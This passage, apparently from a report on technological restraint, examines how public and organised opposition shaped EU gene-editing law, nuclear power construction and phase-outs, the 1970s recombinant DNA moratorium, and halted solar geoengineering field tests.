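Conventional breeders did not need GM approval, so the halt gave them an advantage over their GM rivals. They also had a new tool, marker-assisted breeding, in which a breeder crosses two plants in the usual way and then tests the seedlings' DNA for a marker close to a useful gene. The breeder can discard most seedlings within weeks instead of growing them all to see which ones resist a disease. This works only for genes that plants can pass on by crossing, so it could replace some GM research but not, for example, the work of adding a bacterial insecticide gene to maize. The field-trial counts do not cover conventional crops, so they do not measure how much work moved to marker-assisted breeding.

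Gene editing later became a stronger rival. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. It can switch off or slightly alter one of a plant's own genes without leaving foreign DNA behind. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in 2018 that edited plants were GM organisms under EU law, so they faced the same approval system.

On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a regulation that changes the rules for plants made with what the EU calls "new genomic techniques". The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of edited plants. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category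 2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. The regulation applies from 2028.

Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could not enter category 1 (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). In the 1990s, those farm traits got through development while quality traits stalled. The new law gives the easier route to crops such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes. But organic farming is still excluded, and the EU has no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

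Britain had already largely deregulated gene-edited plants and their field trials after leaving the EU, according to the campaign institute Testbiotech (2026). Researchers in the EU still needed a risk assessment before each trial.

### Had the public changed its mind?

Public opinion showed some early signs of softening. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology*, found less opposition to GM crops and food in Britain after 1999. The softening did not last in most of Europe. In 2010, 27% of Europeans supported GM food and 57% opposed it. Among people with an opinion, support was lower than in 1999 in all 15 older EU member states except Britain. Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, described views on GM food as entrenched, although the wider crisis of confidence after BSE had passed.

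These polls are old and did not cover gene editing, which people may well judge differently. In 1999, 90% of the opponents of GM food and half of its supporters agreed that it threatened the natural order. A gene-edited plant without foreign genes should trouble at least some of them less.

Even so, there is little sign that voters demanded the new law. The Commission proposed it in 2023, and Jessica Polfjärd, who steered it through Parliament, presented it as a victory for farmers, competitiveness and food security. Thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the vote, which followed more than eight years of negotiations, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The law treats category 1 plants as conventional, so food from them will not need a GM label, although 95% of Europeans in the 2002 Eurobarometer wanted clear labels on food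 from GM crops.

Lawmakers therefore seem to have acted without clear evidence that the majority had changed its mind. They avoided the most unpopular crops and relied on a distinction between editing and older genetic modification that had interested the public little. Organised opposition continued, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. In September 2026, *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* argued that the criteria for category 1 were inadequate. The Commission was still deciding what evidence companies would have to provide, so opponents could try to narrow the easier route.

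## Permits, protests and building costs: nuclear power

A company can win approval for a nuclear plant and still lose billions on it, because it has to pay for nearly the whole plant before it sells any electricity. Opponents who delay construction long enough may therefore make the owner give up, and may deter other electricity companies from ordering reactors, even without a general halt like the European one on GM crops.

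### How delay becomes cost

Economists usually compare power plants by their "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it in a single night and pay no interest. Opponents of a plant can raise both this cost and the interest. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, explains that they may delay construction, persuade regulators to impose stricter conditions, or pressure the company into changing its plans.

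At Diablo Canyon in California, protesters feared that an earthquake would damage the reactors. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but opponents could also take their case to state bodies such as the Public Utilities Commission. The plant opened about ten years later than its owner had first projected. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission, then the federal regulator, to rewrite its licensing procedures to comply with a new environmental law. The change delayed other plants already under construction.

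Suppose a company spends $1 billion at the end of each year for five years and borrows all of it at 10% interest. At the end of the fifth year it owes $6.1 billion. If a lawsuit then keeps the finished plant closed for another five years, the debt grows to $9.8 billion, although the plant itself is no different. In general,

debt at opening = S × ((1 + r)^n − 1) ÷ r × (1 + r)^d

where S is the yearly spending, r the interest rate, n the years of construction and d the years of delay afterwards. At 5% interest the same delay would add $1.5 billion instead of $3.7 billion. Delay does more damage when interest rates are high, so nobody can neatly divide the cost of a late plant between the protesters and the banks. A delay before construction starts is much cheaper, because the company has borrowed little by then.

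To estimate the effect of opposition, Benson compared the overnight costs of American coal and nuclear plants that companies started in the 1960s and 1970s with each state's answers to a 1973 survey. For each additional percentage point of a state's respondents who said the government was spending too little on the environment, nuclear plants there cost about 6% more. Nuclear plants in a state one standard deviation (about six points) above average would have cost nearly 40% more. The estimate for coal plants was about 2% per point, which could easily be chance.

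Many environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power, so we would expect this pattern if opposition raised costs. But the coal estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the nuclear one. The number of environmental groups registered in a state also did not clearly predict nuclear costs, even though organised groups bring most of the lawsuits.

### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

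*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that the American nuclear power industry was already in serious trouble before the accident, which many people believe ended its growth. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but it was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

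| Period | US orders and cancellations | Public support for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Orders slow to a trickle, and utilities later cancel every one of them | 70–80% until 1977–1978 |
| 1979–1985 | No new orders, and many cancellations | Falls sharply |
| 1986–1989 | No new orders | Below 40% in some surveys |
| Early 1990s | No new orders | About 50% |

The polling figures come from *Nuclear Cognition*, a review by de Kirby and Nordhaus that aims to help advocates of nuclear power communicate better. Majority opinion seems not to have caused the collapse in orders, because most Americans still approved of nuclear power at the time. Organised opposition could have contributed, since a lawsuit doesn't need majority support. American utilities had not ordered a reactor for eight years when the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986.

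Slower growth in electricity use is a better explanation. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, Americans used about 7% more electricity each year, a rate that doubles consumption in ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3% a year, which adds only a third in ten years. Utilities had ordered plants for the faster rate and ended up with far too many. They normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need for peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 the surplus was between 30% and 41%.

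Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which would have hurt any company with a half-built reactor. Utilities had also managed construction badly. They ordered larger reactors before learning from the smaller ones, and some began building with as little as 10% of the design complete. A group of public utilities in Washington State tried to build five reactors to three different designs and defaulted on its bonds. In 1978 a new law helped independent companies sell power, which gave utilities an alternative to building large plants.

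Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident probably contributed to some of the other 60%. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984 (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). New safety rules raised the cost of unfinished plants just as interest rates peaked. By 1983, utilities had spent about $10 billion on reactors that they then scrapped, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

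The accident may also have prolonged the halt. Companies did not start building another American reactor until 2013. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the delay largely to cheaper gas and the memory of earlier delays. The association represents the nuclear industry, so it might be expected to blame the industry's opponents instead.

### Did safety rules make reactors nine times dearer?

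AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives more weight to regulation. It reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, especially for repeatedly changing the rules during construction.

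The ninefold increase compares two periods that differed in much more than their rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. It also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. However, regulation can raise soft costs too. If an inspector makes a company rebuild a wall, it also has to pay its supervisors for longer.

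AI Impacts puts South Korean construction costs at about a quarter of American ones, and some of that gap must come from factors other than regulation, such as building the same design repeatedly. On this rough comparison, American rules are unlikely to have raised costs ninefold by themselves, unless Korea's own safety rules more than doubled its costs. Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of other causes.

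It is also unclear how much the public was responsible for the rules. AI Impacts suggests two explanations and does not choose between them. The NRC may have had no incentive to care whether anyone built reactors, or activists may have deliberately used the NRC to slow construction.

Researchers disagree about how fast reactor construction costs rose. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the overnight costs of more than half of the world's reactors and found that steep increases were not inevitable, since Korean costs had fallen. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied that overnight costs omit much of a reactor's full cost, and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trend. Because overnight costs exclude the interest that builds up during a delay, they can understate the effect of public opposition.

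Estimates of how much builders learn from experience vary just as widely. Benson cites results ranging from a 38% rise in nuclear costs to a 5.8% fall for each doubling of experience. The 38% comes from a study by Grubler, and better French data later showed that its figures for the newer reactors were too high. Another study found that costs fell by 10% when the same firm built the same design again. The comparable figures are 12% for wind turbines, 15% for gas turbines and 23% for solar panels.

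Opposition may have kept nuclear power from matching these rates. Companies stop learning how to build reactors when they no longer order them, and frequent rule changes make it hard to build the same plant twice. These effects would slow nuclear power relative to its rivals for decades, but Benson did not test for them.

### Accidents as natural experiments

Because nuclear accidents are unplanned, economists can treat them almost as experiments. Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States after Three Mile Island with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the accident. They estimate that without the accident, the country would have about 200 more reactors today and American patents on nuclear energy would be worth about $3 billion more. Companies had little reason to invent better reactors if they expected nobody to buy them.

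The patent result is some evidence that the slump in construction spread to research. The larger claims are much less believable. The estimate that nuclear power could have supplied about 94% of today's American electricity, instead of 18%, is extrapolated from a link between patents and reactor size.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, growth in the number of operating reactors slowed by an average of 0.3 reactors per country per year. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the slowdown was 0.7. The other 19 showed no slowdown in the simplest comparison, but one of about 0.3 after adjustments for income or for each country's trend. They multiplied 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years to get a total of 389 missing reactors.

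This part of the study has no comparison group, since every country heard about Chernobyl. It also counts reactors when they start operating, often ten years or more after a utility orders them. Before 1974, utilities had already ordered most of the American reactors that opened in the mid-1980s. Once those were finished, growth had to stop, with or without Chernobyl. The same delay affects the estimate for Three Mile Island, because a reactor cancelled in 1977 might not reduce the count until 1985.

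The two studies also seem to count many of the same reactors. Poberejsky and Gex attribute 200 missing American reactors to Three Mile Island, while Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 to Chernobyl. Both accidents may have done some harm to the industry, but neither number is a credible estimate of that harm.

### How rivals used the fear

Makarin and colleagues have better evidence about what nuclear power's competitors did after Chernobyl. In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). After the accident, these MPs gave 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month relative to other MPs, when the average MP gave only 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs didn't talk more about hospitals or clean air either, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation. The increase came mainly from 1987, an election year,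 rather than in the first months after the accident.

In the United States after Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress cast more anti-nuclear votes when they received more donations from fossil-fuel companies. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles. Like the dairy farmers who fought margarine, these companies had a commercial interest in making a rival look dangerous. The evidence doesn't show that they stopped any reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and American orders for new reactors had already ended.

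### Which rivals gained, and who died

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within 14 months, every reactor in the country had stopped. Fossil fuels' share of Japan's electricity rose from 62% to 88% in four years, while nuclear power's share fell from over 30% to zero. Poberejsky and Gex report that by 2015 Japan was also spending half as much on nuclear research and development as in 2010.

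Imported fuel cost more, and regions that had relied heavily on reactors saw the largest price rises. Household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014, but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these differences to estimate what happened when people cut back on heating. It compared deaths in 21 cities during similarly cold months before and after prices jumped.

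They estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014, and over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. One projection of the deaths from radiation at Fukushima is 130. That projection leaves out deaths from the evacuation, but the estimate of 4,500 leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

Public fear was only part of the reason Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident. The government would have wanted to inspect its other reactors after three meltdowns even if nobody had protested. Fear better explains why most stayed closed for so long. Two reactors ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015.

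The effect of opinion is clearer in Germany, because the tsunami did not make German reactors more dangerous. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended their licences, but it reversed this three days after the accident, amid large protests. It soon closed about half of the reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, long before investigators had explained what went wrong in Japan. An earlier government had already planned a slower phase-out, so the accident revived an existing policy.

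Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They used hourly records from power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An earlier version of the paper, covered in World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. That number may be too high, because the earlier version also estimated a higher total cost than the 2022 paper.

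Wind and solar power gained little from the closures at first. Wind turbines and solar panels already produce as much as the weather allows, so they can't immediately replace a closed reactor's output, whereas coal and gas plants can burn more fuel. Higher electricity prices may have encouraged people to build more wind and solar farms later, but these studies do not measure that.

In the United States, coal was nuclear power's main rival in the 1970s, and gas benefited later. Between 2010 and 2022, gas rose from 24% to 40% of American electricity and wind from 2% to 10%, while coal fell from 45% to 20%. By then, cheap gas was a more serious problem for nuclear power than protest. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists low gas prices and slow growth in demand among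 the reasons for the industry's decline.

AI Impacts uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, with most of the coal and gas deaths caused by air pollution. At those rates, generating a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, would cause about 20,000 deaths a year with coal and 24 with nuclear power. Modern filters make coal plants less deadly than this, and some cancelled reactors needed no replacement because demand had slowed. Even so, when opposition to nuclear power kept a coal plant running, it favoured the far more dangerous technology.

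### France, Germany and South Korea

People in many countries feared nuclear power, but the consequences depended partly on who could stop a project.

| | Who made the decisions | Where opponents could intervene | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The national government, without a public or parliamentary debate | Mainly in the streets, with limited success | About 70% of electricity from reactors |
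| Germany | Elected governments, some of which included the Green Party | At building sites, then in parliament and government | No construction starts after 1982, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |
| South Korea | An office under the president and one state-controlled company | Almost nowhere until local governments gained power | About 30% of electricity from reactors, at low cost |

France chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis because it had little oil of its own. Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with residents who opposed a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and grew into national organisations and a political party. Germany also had plenty of coal, so it could give up reactors more easily than France could. A comparison of three countries can't separate the effects of these causes.

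In South Korea, opponents of nuclear power gained a way to delay reactors when political reforms gave local politicians more power. Builders planned to start work on new reactors at Yonggwang in December 1995, soon after the reforms, but the county cancelled the construction permits. The country's nuclear programme continued, and stalled only after Fukushima and a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013.

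Benson tested the idea on a larger sample of countries. In full democracies, nuclear plants cost about a third more where regional governments had one standard deviation more power. Regional power had no clear effect on nuclear costs in weaker democracies, or on the cost of oil and gas plants, which attract less opposition than coal or nuclear ones. Protests may not fully explain these results, since decentralised countries could be worse at managing any large, complicated project. But the results fit Dieter Rucht's finding that equally strong protests led to different outcomes in different political systems.

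Governments can also reduce opposition by paying for consent. Before Fukushima, Japan gave money to towns near planned reactors and to local farmers and fishermen, and it built its plants faster and more cheaply than the United States did.

However, a government that keeps central control and shuts out its critics may build reactors quickly for decades and then lose public trust all at once after an accident. It may also miss warnings that would have prevented the accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the public came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with secrecy, corruption and decisions by too few people.

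### The revival of 2025 and 2026

In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% in 2025. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that over the long run, opinion follows worries about energy shortages more closely than fear of accidents, because most people seldom think about reactors but do notice when energy is expensive.

Recent events fit this view. On the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, the Associated Press ran the headline *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026). Weibezahn (2026) describes nuclear power as a renewed focus of debate after the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and more frequent extreme weather. If shortages make both voters and electricity companies keener on reactors, support from both groups will recover at the same time even if neither influences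 the other.

Data centres, which use large amounts of electricity day and night, are a new group of customers for nuclear power. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. Cheap gas had helped to close the reactor five years earlier, so the new customer is a more obvious reason for the restart than a change in public opinion. A restart also avoids most construction costs, and the neighbours are already used to a reactor there.

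By the end of 2025, the American nuclear revival consisted mostly of restarts, agreements and plans. Nobody was building a large commercial reactor in the United States. The last two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. Their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, according to Makarin and colleagues, and they finally cost more than $30 billion. Two utilities in South Carolina had abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 because of similar delays and overruns.

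These projects ran into trouble without a national backlash like that of the 1980s. Companies had lost much of their experience during the long gap in construction, and earlier opposition may have contributed to that gap. Makarin and colleagues report that the NRC takes six to seven years to approve a plant, while recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. China was building roughly half of the world's new reactors at the end of 2025.

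## Permission to experiment: recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering

Opponents of nuclear power mostly fought over building sites, and engineers could still run experiments. In recombinant DNA research and solar geoengineering, people stopped experiments. In 1974 biologists halted some of their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and they resumed it the next year. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Its opponents have stopped several small outdoor tests, including one that Harvard University planned for years and abandoned in 2024.

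### Biologists halt their own work

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Donald Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH during most of the controversy, traces its start to 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was then planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg to object. A few months later, Berg postponed putting the DNA into the bacterium.

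By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to join DNA, using an enzyme that cuts it and leaves "sticky" ends that attach to other pieces. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that he knew of nobody who had broken this moratorium.

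The scientists do not seem to have given in to a hostile public. When the journal Science printed the conference's letter in September 1973, an editorial in the same issue concluded from a recent poll that friends of science had little to worry about.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 request for a pause but now wanted it to end without detailed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for injuries and that the secretary of labor could gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning a large majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen,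 who objected to endorsing something without seeing the wording. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules within about a day.

### Containing the experiments

NIH replaced the interim rules with detailed guidelines in mid-1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, meaning barriers that keep organisms inside the laboratory. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels:

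| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating sprays of fine droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out |

The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of organisms that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. Biological and physical containment could partly replace each other, so for some experiments with primate DNA, scientists could use an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory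 or an EK3 strain in a P3 one.

No suitable weak strain existed when the scientists met at Asilomar. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued there for developing one, and the geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered to do it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. Curtiss's strain, called χ1776, could not make two substances it needed to grow and divide, so researchers had to supply them. Bile also killed it, so it could not live in the gut. Having several weaknesses helped, because a chance mutation could undo one of them (for bile, in perhaps one cell in ten million or fewer).

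The controversy had created a demand for this safety technology, since few biologists would otherwise have chosen bacteria that were harder to grow. *Safety by design*, a review of biosafety methods, notes that biologists eventually dropped χ1776 for strains that were easier to work with. Many ordinary laboratory strains still have similar defects, partly because the defects are useful. A researcher can put the missing gene on the same piece of DNA as the gene under study, so that only bacteria that have taken up that DNA will grow.

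Faster development of the weakened strain also sped up the research it was meant to make safe. Experiments that required an EK2 host could not begin until NIH had approved one, so Curtiss's safety work removed an obstacle to the riskier experiments.

### Cambridge and Congress

The public became involved only after scientists had publicised their own fears. In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports that on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to certain experiments. The council later extended the halt.

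It also asked a board of citizens to review the evidence. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council put most of its recommendations into law. For example, universities had to include laboratory technicians on their safety committees and train staff for this kind of work.

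Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. In early 1977 most observers expected one to pass, but none did. NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it funded the vast majority of the projects. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Scientists had meanwhile gathered evidence that K-12 was very unlikely to become dangerous, and participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that it did not pose a serious hazard. Curtiss, who in 1974 had wanted stricter limits than Berg's committee did, came to regard work with K-12 as harmless. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and loosened them further in later years.

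### How much time biologists lost

The restrictions overlapped, and each affected different researchers:

| Restriction | Work affected | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium, 1974–1975 | Two kinds of experiment worldwide | 7 months |
| Cambridge halt, 1976–1977 | Certain experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 7 months |
| NIH guidelines before they were relaxed, 1976–1978 | Strict containment for many experiments, and a ban on a few | 2½ years |

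Scott Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes a two-year moratorium, apparently because he counts the time until the 1976 guidelines. But interim rules allowed many experiments from February 1975.

An accidental breach of the guidelines shows how long one rule could delay a project. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), inserted the rat insulin gene into bacteria. To carry the gene, he used a small ring of DNA that NIH's committee had approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that the experiment had worked. He then destroyed the bacteria and, after NIH certified a different carrier in April, repeated the experiment with that one. UCSF announced the result on 23 May, so the rule had delayed the team by less than twelve weeks. Cook-Deegan adds that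 the uncertified carrier was the safer of the two.

Human insulin was much harder to pursue under the guidelines. Researchers who used natural human genes needed a P4 laboratory, and most of those in the United States were military. A Harvard team spent a month at a military research centre at Porton Down in England, and Ullrich went to a French laboratory owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. Ullrich's attempt failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey.

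Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded, avoided the problem by having chemists build the insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines didn't cover synthetic DNA, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. In 1978 it became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. The rules favoured chemical synthesis over the rival method of copying natural genes, though synthesis had other advantages for a company that wanted a product. Biologists could learn more from natural genes about how cells use their DNA, which is one reason the university teams had preferred them.

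Stern also notes that methods for reading and synthesising DNA improved considerably while some recombinant work was on hold. The moratorium did not necessarily shift effort to these methods. The best-known synthetic gene of the time had taken 24 researchers nine years, so most of the work on it must have come before the moratorium.

Most researchers probably lost less than a year. Those who wanted to work with tumour viruses may have lost up to four and a half years, from July 1974 to the end of 1978. These estimates rely on the dates of the rules because nobody has compared recombinant DNA with a similar field that had no restrictions. Useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted in 1975, but in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) attribute the delay to unexpected technical difficulties. In 1977, the president of the biotechnology company Cetus still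 thought engineered insulin was at least five years away, so even Genentech's progress the next year came sooner than this informed outsider expected.

### Prudence or false alarm

Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, argue that scientists' restraint helped them avoid a restrictive national law. Officials were willing to adopt guidelines instead, which were strict at first but easier to relax than a law would have been. Cook-Deegan makes a similar point about genetic changes that children would inherit. American regulators refused to review proposals for such changes, but they could reconsider by announcing a new policy. Germany had made the procedure a crime, so its parliament would have had to amend the law.

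However, the bills in Congress came after Asilomar, and the scientists' own warnings had done much to prompt them. The scientists' restraint may therefore have helped to defeat legislation that it had also helped to provoke. Watson came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

Watson and the other scientists who saw no risk in recombinant DNA were right, as Berg and Singer accept. By the time Berg and Singer wrote, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson replies that critics should judge the decision by what people knew in 1975. At that time, many of the new researchers were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and some laboratories still moved virus cultures by sucking them into glass tubes by mouth. Better laboratory safety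 was worth having even if recombinant DNA was harmless. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that Berg later considered this improvement in safety one of the meeting's most important results.

A seven-month pause was a small delay to accept in order to learn more about a danger that nobody could yet assess. Keeping the strict rules until late 1978 is harder to defend, because much of the reassuring evidence was available by 1977.

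### The tests that never finished

Sunlight reflection has been much harder to test. One proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most clouds, where they would scatter some sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet for a year or two in the same way. Another proposal is to spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have released up to about two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measured how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and instruments without releasing any particles.

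In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups demanded the cancellation of a balloon flight planned by a Harvard solar geoengineering project. They objected to where the research might lead. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called the flight off in March. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard announced in March 2024 that it had ended the project. The opponents were a few organisations, and most Swedes had probably never heard of the flight, so the case is better evidence of the power of organised opposition than of public opinion.

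The following month, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to see how the particles spread through the air and did not intend to alter any clouds. City officials had not known about the test in advance and ordered it stopped in May. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume. Documents that came out in 2025 showed that the team had hoped to follow it with a far larger test over the ocean, which suggests that residents' suspicions about its further plans had some basis.

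State legislators went further. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances intended to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025. Many supporters were worried about "chemtrails", chemicals that a conspiracy theory claims aircraft secretly spray on the population. The bans also cover genuine research, although none of the best-known tests had been planned for those states.

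### Carbon removal pulls ahead

The main alternative for dealing with greenhouse gases already in the air is carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and stores it. Some companies capture the gas with chemicals, while others burn plants for energy and capture the carbon dioxide the plants had absorbed. Carbon removal acts slowly but addresses the cause of warming, whereas reflecting sunlight would work within a year or so but only mask some of the effects, so the two aren't exact substitutes.

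*Applying the multi-level perspective to climate geoengineering* (Herman and Sovacool, 2024) cites an estimate of $4.1 billion in public money for carbon removal research and demonstration between 2010 and 2022. By the time of the study, companies had opened 27 plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, and another 130 were planned. Two of the largest recent commitments to solar geoengineering are about £57 million from a British government agency and about $75 million from investors in a start-up called Stardust. The carbon removal estimate is about 27 times their combined total of roughly $150 million.

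This funding gap does not measure the effect of opposition, because carbon removal needs factories, while most solar geoengineering research uses cheap computer models. The figures also cover different years and show only the level of funding, so they can't show whether the gap widened after the protests. Opponents clearly did change the kind of research that scientists could do. Engineers have been learning from full-scale carbon removal plants, while the Harvard team never released any dust.

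Carbon removal also has critics, who fear that it gives governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly. But it is generally considered less risky than solar geoengineering, and some companies support it. Oil companies buy carbon dioxide to force more oil out of the ground, and owners of fossil-fuel plants hope that removing carbon will let them keep their plants running. Still, high costs have kept the amount of carbon removed small.

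### Where the outdoor tests went

Opposition to university tests has not stopped all outdoor work. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. When the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, the company moved its launches to the United States. The releases were too small to cool anything and produced little science.

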